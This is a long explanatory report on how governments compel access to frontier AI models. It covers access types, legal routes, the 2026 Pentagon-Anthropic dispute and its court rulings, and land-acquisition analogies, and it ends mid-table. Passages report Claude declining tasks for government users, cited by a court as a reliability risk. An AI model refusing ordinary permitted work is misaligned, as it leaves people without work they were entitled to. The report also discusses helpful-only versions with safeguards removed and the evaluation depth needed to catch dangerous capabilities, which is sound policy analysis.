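# Procedures for government compelled access to frontier AI models

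## What access to a model means and how a government can get it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Very few companies can build one. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked for some years on the technical side of such a company, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI as of early 2026. In government, armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use these models, testing bodies want to examine them before release, and those who defend public networks want help finding software flaws before attackers do.

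Usually the developer agrees to give the government access. Sometimes it refuses or sets conditions, and the government may then have legal means to insist. Compelled access is access that a government obtains by legal order, regardless of the developer's wishes. The procedural questions are what a government should do before it issues such an order, and whether it must first make the developer a definite offer and try to agree terms.

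"Access" to a model can mean holding a copy of it or sending requests to a copy that the developer runs. A trained model consists of its model weights, the numbers it has learned, and anyone who holds a copy of them can run it with enough computers. Developers that sell access normally keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests through a programming interface (API). Several things limit what these customers can do. The developer trains the model to decline some requests and uses separate programs, called classifiers, to filter inputs and outputs. The contract also includes usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses even where the model would comply. The parties can remove a usage restriction by signing an amendment, but removing a trained refusal requires more training.

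### Five kinds of access

The mildest demand is for priority use of the product as sold. The government gets the same model on the same terms as other customers, but its requests go to the front of the queue. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this kind of priority as a regular part of American defence procurement, including for software. The developer must set aside computing capacity, and it loses some revenue and goodwill from the customers who wait. It keeps its weights, training methods and contract terms. When the order or contract ends, the developer ends the government's access by closing the account.

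Evaluation access lets officials test a model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this access by depth. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, possibly from a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next piece of text, and train the model further on their own data. With white-box access, they can fully inspect and alter the model's internal states. Testers cannot try every prompt a user might type, so a black-box test can miss a dangerous capability that a deeper test would find.

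The developer has to supply staff to set up and oversee all this, and deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets. A tester may be able to work out a model's size and part of its design from the probabilities alone, and white-box access might, in the worst case, allow someone to reconstruct the weights. A malicious tester could also use the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, for instance. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of these risks by running even deep tests through an API, so that the weights stay on the developer's servers, and by issuing accounts that expire automatically. Testers will still keep what they have learned after their accounts expire.

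A government may instead want to use the model without the developer's usage restrictions. This requires no engineering, only removing terms from the contract, but the developer then loses its say over what the customer does with the model. Rozenshtein expects the two sides to dispute whether this changes the product. A government would argue that the weights and capabilities are identical, and a developer would answer that it has never sold the service to anyone without those terms. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario of how such a conflict might escalate, officials win a contract free of restrictions, but the model still declines their requests because the refusals are in its weights. As long as the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can physically cut off the service, though if a legal order requires access, doing so would break the law. This kind of access also loses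 value over time. In the same scenario, an existing system falls behind the best commercial models within a quarter, which is a guess, but a reasonable one for a field where the leading companies change places within weeks.

A demand for a retrained model goes further, since the developer must now make something. Developers can already make models with fewer restrictions. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* reports that Anthropic had already built one for national security work, Claude Gov, and helpful-only versions exist for testing. The same article argues that safety training shapes how a model reasons throughout, so removing it produces a different system whose behaviour in high-stakes settings nobody can predict. That is probably too strong, but someone does have to test each variant afresh before relying on it. Retraining takes researchers' time and computing,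 and the developer may also lose the researchers. jhallard expects the specialists in making models behave as intended to leave first, because they have strong convictions and enough money to act on them, and expects investors to value the company less afterwards. The developer can later stop serving the retrained model, as it can any other, but it cannot get back the work, and a version without refusals now exists that a thief could steal or a later order could demand.

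The most intrusive demand is for a copy of the model weights. The developer hands over the files and, in practice, the software and advice needed to run them. The government can then use the model for any purpose, train it to stop refusing requests and make further copies, all without asking the developer. No one can reliably withdraw this access. Officials may promise to delete the files, but the developer has no sure way to check that they did, and each new place the files are stored gives thieves another target. However, the government gets only that model, not later ones or the people who would build them.

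This ranking is inexact in one place, because white-box evaluation exposes more of a developer's secrets than unrestricted use does but gives the government far less freedom to use the model.

### Five routes

Governments ordinarily get access by buying it, under a contract the developer is free to decline. That freedom is limited in the US because, as the legal publication Lawfare points out, the government is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. It can write the access it wants into its standard terms. In 2026 officials proposed contract terms that would let the government do as it wishes with the AI tools it buys, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. A developer could still refuse those terms, but it would lose the government's business.

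Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives the government access to a model, mostly for testing, without being legally required to. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, agreed with the three companies to study models with reduced or removed safeguards in classified environments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design a wider framework in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Lawfare reports that an earlier plan had set the period at 90 days. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing.

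Outsiders cannot yet judge the American framework because officials finalized it in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. A weakness of any voluntary arrangement is that the developer can narrow it or leave. Anthropic and OpenAI can do either with the private evaluation firms whose work they promote, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). An agreement may also be voluntary mainly in name. Mondaq describes the American framework as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

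Under a standing legal duty, the legislature decides in advance that every developer whose model meets some test must give access on conditions fixed by law, so officials don't need to single one out. The United States has no such federal rule. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory evaluation before release, but none of the bills had become law by late November 2026, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which gives officials information about models but does not let them use the models. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to a standing duty. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations means at least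 20 business days. They also report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

With an order to supply, an official requires a particular company to provide a particular product or service. The company still owns and runs the model, but the government becomes a customer it cannot refuse. In the United States, the main instrument is the rated order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute. The company must accept a rated order and perform it ahead of other work, subject to listed exceptions. An order to supply works well for getting priority use of a model but poorly for getting a retrained one, because it is unclear whether officials can make a company provide a product it does not already make.

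In a compulsory acquisition, a government uses its legal powers to take property or rights, normally for payment. This is the natural route for a government that wants its own copy of the weights so that it does not depend on a supplier's continued service. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. An American official who wanted to seize weights would therefore need another legal authority.

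### The parts of a definite offer

A definite offer is a written proposal that the developer can accept as it stands. It states the access wanted, its purpose, its duration, the security conditions and the price, all of which the parties would otherwise dispute later. The offer specifies which of the five kinds of access the government wants, and Rozenshtein argues that the lawfulness of compulsion depends on the kind. The stated purpose lets the developer judge whether narrower access would be enough. The security conditions determine who may access the model, where, and what happens to the records. The price has to cover computing and staff and, if the developer hands over the weights, some allowance for lost secrecy.

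Suppose a government wants to know whether an unreleased model can break into industrial control systems. It might propose that ten named officials query a helpful-only version through an API for 20 business days, with their accounts expiring on the last day. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and the officials would not show the results to any competitor. The government would pay a stated sum for computing and for two engineers' time. A developer can accept an offer this specific in an afternoon, or object to one clause and propose another, so that both sides know how much they disagree.

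A request for "cooperation" gives the developer no specific terms to accept. A developer that declines to "work with us on national security" might still have agreed to 20 days of testing under guard, so its refusal is poor evidence that bargaining has failed. The executive order of June 2026 is somewhere between a request and an offer. It sets a maximum period and lists subjects that the conditions must cover, including confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, but it leaves the conditions themselves to be worked out and does not specify a price.

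An ultimatum has a demand, a deadline and a penalty. The Pentagon gave Anthropic one in February 2026, telling it to allow unrestricted military use by that Friday or risk losing its contract, the Associated Press reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). A definite offer may also have a deadline, and a government that can compel access can hardly pretend its offer has none. But the recipient of a definite offer knows what it would give, for how long and in return for what, and has time to propose its own terms.

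Priority use is simple to describe in an offer, but a retrained model is hard to describe because, as jhallard stresses, no one can specify the outcome of training very precisely in advance. A careful buyer would probably have to list tests that the new model must pass.

### How compulsory acquisition works

The law of compulsory acquisition (eminent domain in the United States, compulsory purchase in England) developed mainly around land. A road authority might need forty adjoining plots. If thirty-nine owners sell, the last can demand a very high price, knowing that the road is worthless with a gap in it. Refusing or delaying a sale to get a higher price or better terms is called holdout. A power to take the plot overcomes holdout, but it also threatens every owner who has an honest reason to refuse, so the law puts conditions on its use.

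The taking must serve a public purpose and have legal authority, normally a statute that gives the government body power over that type of property. Many systems expect the body to try to agree a purchase before it uses compulsion. An exhaustion requirement makes compulsion lawful only after attempts to obtain the property on reasonable terms have failed. The government must also pay the owner. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure this by market value. The owner can ask a court or tribunal to decide whether the taking was lawful and whether the sum was right.

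These steps need not come in that order. In an immediate taking, the government gets possession at once and the parties settle the price afterwards. Requisition, the compulsory acquisition of goods or of their use for defence or an emergency, commonly works this way too. Both still include payment and review, but they shorten or skip the attempt to agree beforehand. Most of the disagreement about AI models concerns that step.

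Land is an imperfect guide to model weights. An owner whose land is taken no longer has it, but a developer whose weights the government copies can keep selling the same model and loses only control and secrecy. If a court later finds the taking unlawful, the government cannot restore that secrecy the way it could return land. The holdout problem also differs. An agency that merely wants a capable model can often use a competitor's, so one company's refusal may matter little. But an agency that wants to find out whether a particular model is dangerous needs access from the one company that has it.

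There are four competing views on the right procedure. The first is that a government should make the developer a definite offer and try to agree on terms before compelling access. The second is that, where security is at stake, it should order access first and settle the terms and price later. The third is that it should rely only on voluntary agreements and accept that developers will occasionally refuse. The fourth is that the legislature should impose a standing duty on all frontier developers, so that access never depends on a bargain with one company or an order against it.

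## Two government demands on Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice made a demand of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and gave it very little time to respond. In February the Pentagon wanted the company to drop its last two restrictions on military use of Claude. In June an export-control directive restricted who could use a newer model, Claude Fable 5. The Pentagon dispute is much better documented because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its emails and memoranda in court.

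### The contract the Pentagon wanted to change

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Neither side disputes most of the history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

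For a long time the Pentagon did not object to this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new internal platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before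 AI changed what surveillance could do. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. AP reported that by late February Anthropic was the only one of its peers that had not supplied its technology to the new network.

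The Pentagon argued for the term on the grounds that a supplier should have no say in military operations. Michael later testified that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If his account of the meeting is accurate, the objection was serious, because commanders can't plan operations that depend on a phone call to a vendor. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a statement by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, that the military needs "full access" to Anthropic's models if it builds them into sensitive systems. But the Pentagon also said, according to AP, that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were arguing about who would decide on such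 uses, and neither pointed to a planned operation that the restrictions would have stopped.

### Three days in February

On Tuesday 24 February, Amodei and some colleagues met Hegseth. The government does not dispute the account that Anthropic's head of policy gave of this meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then told Anthropic to agree to "all lawful uses" by 5:00 pm that Friday, 27 February. (The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, later gave the time as 5:01.)

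Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of work with the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day, citing people familiar with the meeting.

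A supply-chain-risk designation lets an official exclude a supplier from sensitive government systems because of what might be hidden in its products. Congress, worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, first gave the Pentagon this power in 2010.

That Thursday, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Parnell repeated the deadline on social media but mentioned only termination and designation. AP took this as a retreat from using the Defense Production Act, and the Pentagon did not use the Act.

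At 3:47 pm on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said that the decision was final and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

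Officials ordered Anthropic to supply something at only one point, when Hegseth wrote that the company would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during this phase-out, even though Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

On Monday 2 March, one business day after the announcements, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The exclusion took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal to the department. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

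Michael's memorandum is the fullest statement of the government's reasons from that week. He wrote that the problem had begun as a manageable business negotiation and grown into a threat to national security. By his account, Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, and used private talks for publicity. One of its executives had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael feared that the company might disable or alter the model during combat if it thought someone had crossed its red lines.

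Anthropic answered in court that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Before the designation, the company had told the Pentagon that it did not object to how the military had used Claude in the operation.

The threatened penalty was far larger than the $200 million contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and over a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about the relationship. Both figures come from Anthropic, but the government did not rebut them.

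### What the courts decided

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and it filed in both on 9 March. It took the designation under the older procurement law, section 3252 of title 10, to Judge Lin in California, along with the President's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February. It took the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

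The first rulings were provisional and reached different results. On 26 March Judge Lin blocked the measures before her and restored the status quo from before 27 February. Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

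Judge Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, finding for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it did not know that officials considered it a possible saboteur, and it learned the factual basis for that suspicion only after it had sued. The lack of notice mattered because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

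The government can act before giving notice in a real emergency, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned. Judge Lin found no such urgency here. The Pentagon tests each Claude model and decides when to install it, so it had time to exchange letters with Anthropic about any concern over a future version. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The court required the government to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before applying the label.

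Judge Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them in public, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that they announced the decision on a Friday and wrote the justification on the Monday. She also cited Michael's "very close" email and the earlier threat to treat the company as essential to national defence. The threat is weaker evidence than it looks, since an army can depend on a supplier it does not trust. The email is much harder to explain. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, under which the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. An official who is negotiating with a company is badly placed to certify that it is dangerous, or that negotiations have failed.

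Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth repeated the statute's wording in his determination and discussed no alternatives in his six letters to congressional committees. Judge Lin noted an obvious alternative, which was for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems through ordinary procurement with Anthropic's help. The government replied that this would not have addressed the use of Claude in subcontractors' products. She found no sign of that concern in Michael's memorandum and thought existing rules on subcontractors could probably have addressed it.

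Judge Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out his order. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. The outcome differed from the one under section 3252 partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held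 that training Claude to decline certain tasks is manipulation in this sense, whatever the developer's motive.

The majority also viewed the facts differently. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited occasions when Claude had declined tasks for government users. The majority reasoned that a company willing to enforce its contract terms through training might supply a model that failed at a critical moment. That is a fair worry about trained refusals, but the best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. The two prohibitions in dispute with the Pentagon were contract terms.

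The majority found the notice sufficient because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest the decision afterwards. FASCSA ordinarily gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but Hegseth had determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action. Reconsideration was slow, and the Clearinghouse's docket shows that Anthropic reported the Pentagon's decision on 4 June, three months after the exclusion took effect.

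According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said in its later petition for a rehearing that the majority had also argued that any missing steps were harmless because they would not have affected the Secretary's decision. If that account is fair, the argument is a poor one. A hearing is least likely to change the mind of an official who has already announced that his decision is final, so the rule would excuse the officials who most need to hold one. Judge Lin refused to make the same assumption, and the D.C. Circuit itself had also refused to make it in Hesai's case.

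The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that immediate designation was the only option reasonably available, which Anthropic had challenged, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, had argued along similar lines. In a statement on the August ruling, AFPI said that a vendor able to withhold or condition critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

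Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from hostile tampering, which did not include an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk designation as a threat to national security. That reading of FASCSA gives an official most of the force of a compulsory order without the payment, limits or prior hearing that such an order might require.

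The FASCSA designation therefore remains in force, although Anthropic defeated the other one (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief that accused the Pentagon of deciding first and finding reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not ruled, and Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). He noted that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major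 cases since 2018.

Neither court had to decide whether a government may compel access to a model, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead. Judge Lin's ruling on notice would not automatically apply to an access order. She based it on the combination of damage to the company's reputation and loss of its right to compete for government work, and a narrow, unpublicized access order might cause neither. In that case, a company would have to show that the order deprived it of something else the Constitution protects.

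### The February demand as an offer

The Pentagon's demand had some elements of a definite offer. The access it wanted was clear: the same model without the two prohibitions. Anthropic could accept by signing. Security conditions were largely settled, because the company had its clearance and the Pentagon already tested and ran the models on systems Anthropic could not access.

The stated purpose was the weakest part of the Pentagon's demand. "All lawful uses" covers everything the military might legally do, including two things the Pentagon said it did not want to do, so Anthropic could not judge whether something narrower would be enough. If the real concern was a missile-defence system that must fire faster than a person can approve each shot, the Pentagon could have asked for an exception for that system, with a list of tests Claude must pass first. Engineers could then have examined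 Amodei's objection about reliability. The account of the 24 February meeting does not suggest that Hegseth proposed such an exception, or that he named a duration or a price for the change, though the existing agreement may have been meant to cover the duration and price.

The Pentagon negotiated for longer than the three-day deadline suggests. Its officials had been discussing the restrictions with Anthropic since the autumn and had traded drafts for nearly twelve weeks before the meeting. If a law had required the government to attempt agreement before using compulsion, a court might well have found that it had done so. On the other hand, Hegseth's own memorandum allowed until July, the President acted before the deadline expired, and Michael thought a deal was close five days after the talks had supposedly failed. A defender of the Pentagon could argue that the threats brought the deal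 close. They may have, but the two sides never signed.

The designation also did not fit the demand, because it punished Anthropic and deprived the Pentagon of the model. Using the Defense Production Act would at least have produced the access Hegseth wanted. By his account there were many other vendors, so he could have ended the contract and bought from one of them. He had little ground for threatening compulsion unless he needed Claude, in which case excluding Anthropic defeated his purpose.

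Meanwhile, other parts of the government were getting access from Anthropic by asking. In April, with the dispute in court and Judge Lin's first order in force, the company briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access for defensive cybersecurity work, without charging national security customers. On 17 April Amodei discussed further collaboration with the White House, and the press reported that the National Security Agency was already deploying the model. Anthropic was willing to work with the national security agencies, and in February it had objected to two specific uses.

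### The June directive on Fable 5

An export control restricts who may receive a technology, usually to keep it from foreign countries or people. In June 2026 the US government imposed one on Claude Fable 5 and reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Access to the model was later restored. The directive gave the government no access to the model, so it is not an example of compelled access, but it shows how little notice an American developer may get when officials decide that a model is a security matter.

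A company may be able to switch off accounts in ninety minutes, but it cannot establish whether the order is lawful, work out which customers it covers and propose something narrower in that time. In February, Anthropic at least had three days and already knew from months of talks what the Pentagon wanted.

Most parts of a definite offer don't apply to an order like this, because the government was not asking for anything it would use or pay for. The developer still needs to know which users the order covers, what danger it addresses, when it ends and who can hear an objection, but it can receive all of that with the order and argue afterwards. Short notice is also easier to defend here than it was in February. If officials believe that dangerous users already have access to a model, several days of discussion would give those users several more days with it, as in Judge Lin's example of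 a group that moves its money when warned. The Pentagon had no comparable reason to hurry in February, when it was asking for wider use of a model it already had.

The restoration also matters because a developer can reverse a mistaken suspension, although customers will have lost some work and the company some revenue and trust. A government willing to suspend first and hear objections later should not assume that the same timetable suits an order to hand over model weights, because nobody can reverse the handover.

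## The case for making an offer first

Supporters of an exhaustion requirement accept that a government may sometimes have to compel access to a model. They argue that officials should first send the developer a definite offer, give it a fair chance to accept or propose changes, and issue an order only if that fails.

### What an offer achieves

To write an offer, officials have to decide which model they want, who will use it, for how many weeks, and which budget will pay for it. They may end up asking for less as a result. An agency that at first wants "full access" may find that none of its staff has a use for the model weights and that it has nowhere secure to keep them. The Pentagon's February demand covered two uses the Pentagon said it did not want, and writing an offer first might have narrowed it.

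The developer may then propose a less burdensome way to meet the same need, because it knows its systems better than any official does. Suppose an agency asks for the weights because it fears the company could cut off service in the middle of an operation. The company might offer to install the model on the agency's classified network, where the company could no longer access it, while keeping its ownership and contract terms. The Pentagon already ran Claude in roughly this way. An agency that begins with an order may hear of such an alternative only months later, in court.

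Cooperation also matters more with models than with land. A road authority needs nothing from a farmer once it has the field, but an agency that obtains a model will want the developer's engineers to explain the model's odd behavior, and within months it will want the next model. Although an order can make a company hand over files, it can't easily make researchers stay in their jobs or volunteer what they know. It's uncertain how much an order would reduce goodwill, though. Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos while it was suing the Pentagon, so a dispute with one part of a government doesn't always stop a company from helping another.

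Finally, an offer gives a court a written record to review. A judge can compare the government's offer with the developer's answer to see what the two sides still disagreed about when the order came. Without those documents, the judge has to rely on competing memories of meetings, such as Emil Michael's account of what Anthropic's leaders expected on 4 December. A company that turned down 20 days of guarded testing at a fair price will also find it hard to argue that the order was unnecessary.

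However, negotiation takes time, and a developer that wants to stall can keep proposing changes. A workable rule therefore can't require the government to keep negotiating until the developer is satisfied, or to pay whatever the developer asks. Legislators have had to set similar limits before, for government acquisition of land and war supplies.

### The American procedure for land

A 1971 law, now section 4651 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out how federal agencies should buy land. Congress wanted to encourage and speed up purchases by agreement, keep disputes out of court, treat owners consistently and promote public confidence.

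Unless the property is of low value, the agency must appraise it before opening negotiations and let the owner accompany the appraiser, who might otherwise miss a well or a drainage problem. The head of the agency then sets an amount that he or she believes is just compensation, which cannot be less than the approved appraisal. This amount excludes any change in value caused by the government's own project. The owner isn't paid more because news of a planned road has doubled the price of a field, or less because the prospect of demolition has made a house unsaleable.

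Next, the agency promptly offers the full amount, with a written summary of how it arrived at the figure. It isn't supposed to start with a low bid, so an owner who trusts the agency and accepts immediately should not be worse off for doing so. The agency must make "every reasonable effort to acquire expeditiously real property by negotiation".

The agency may not try to force agreement on the price by bringing forward the date of condemnation (the court process for taking land), putting off negotiations, delaying the deposit of the money, or taking "any other action coercive in nature".

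If the talks fail, the agency must start formal condemnation proceedings itself; it may not occupy the land and leave the owner to sue. Before it takes possession, it must pay the agreed price or deposit at least the appraised value with the court. As far as practicable, it also schedules its work to give a business 90 days' written notice before the business must move.

Under this procedure, reasonable effort is enough. The agency does not have to show that its need is urgent or that it has exhausted every other means.

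Much of this procedure would carry over to a request to test a model. The agency could estimate the cost of computing and staff time with the developer's engineers present, then offer the full amount. The rule on project effects would also be useful, because it would prevent a developer from charging extra when the army suddenly needed its model and prevent the government from paying less because its own threats had scared away the developer's customers. Appraisal would work badly for model weights, because developers hardly ever sell them and an appraiser would have no comparable sales to use.

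### The English guidance

In England, the body that wants the land, often a local council, makes a compulsory purchase order, but a separate confirming authority must approve the order before the body can carry it out. For a road scheme, this authority is the transport secretary. The housing ministry's *Guidance on the Compulsory Purchase Process* (MHCLG, June 2026) explains what confirming authorities look for.

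An authority should make an order only if there is a compelling case in the public interest and it has made reasonable efforts to buy the land by agreement. It must give evidence of those efforts. How much it has to do depends on the owner. One letter that gets no reply is unlikely to be enough, but an authority may stop trying if the owner has made clear that he doesn't want to communicate. If an owner refuses to sell but will discuss how the purchase would affect him, the authority should still discuss that with him.

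The authority should also make a reasonable first offer. When deciding what it can afford, it may count the legal fees, staff time and delay that an early agreement would avoid. By the same reasoning, an agency could pay a developer somewhat more than the cost of testing if this prevented a lawsuit.

The authority can start the compulsory process and prepare the order while it negotiates, as long as it makes clear that it is still willing to buy. The ministry warns that waiting for talks to break down can waste valuable time, and thinks that visible preparation encourages owners to engage. The previous edition, MHCLG's *Guidance on the compulsory purchase process* (2025), gave the same advice but described compulsory purchase as "a last resort". The new edition instead describes it as a means of assembling land where attempts to agree have failed. The law firm TLT's *Reforms to MHCLG's Compulsory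 Purchase Guidance 2026* (2026) concludes that the new edition does not fundamentally change the legal tests.

Drafting the order during the talks partly answers the complaint about delay. If a ministry started drafting its order on the day it sent its offer, the talks would add only the time they continued after the draft was finished.

An English authority, like an American one, can act without an urgent need. But it must show that it has sufficiently compelling reasons for seeking the power now, has a clear idea of how it will use the land, and is likely to have the resources to do so within a reasonable time. An agency that demanded a copy of the weights before it had a secure building or enough computers to run them would fail the last two conditions.

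An authority also has a limited power to enter land and survey it before deciding whether to acquire it. It should ask permission first. If it then uses the power, it must give at least 14 days' notice and pay for any damage, and it may use force only with a magistrate's warrant. An official who finds a trade secret during the survey and discloses it for another purpose commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. This power is the closest parallel in land law to evaluation access, because officials inspect first, under strict secrecy rules, and may find that they don't need to acquire anything.

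The guidance is less helpful on national security. Ministers have compulsory purchase powers of their own, but their departments follow internal guidance instead.

### Requisition in wartime

Congress has required the government to negotiate first even in wartime, when its needs are often more urgent than a council's need for land. When it gave the President power to requisition military supplies during the Second World War, it included a stricter negotiation requirement than the one it later wrote for land.

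Time magazine reported in October 1941 that President Roosevelt had just signed a "bitterly fought" requisition bill. The official in charge of supply priorities had told Congress that more than a million pounds of copper, some of it "undoubtedly Axis-owned", lay out of reach in American warehouses during a severe shortage. The new law, U.S. Congress' *To authorize the President of the United States to requisition property* (1941), let the President take such property after determining that the country needed it for defence, that the need was "immediate and impending" and allowed neither delay nor resort to another source of supply, and that the government had exhausted all other means of obtaining its use on fair and reasonable terms.

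Congress re-enacted the third test in 1943. According to ChanRobles' *Act Oct. 16, 1941, ch. 445, 55 Stat. 742*, a note on the statute's history, the power lasted until June 1946. Four years later, at the start of the Korean War, Congress put the same three tests into Title II of the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, though the two laws differed in other respects.

| | 1941 Act | 1950 Act |
|---|---|---|
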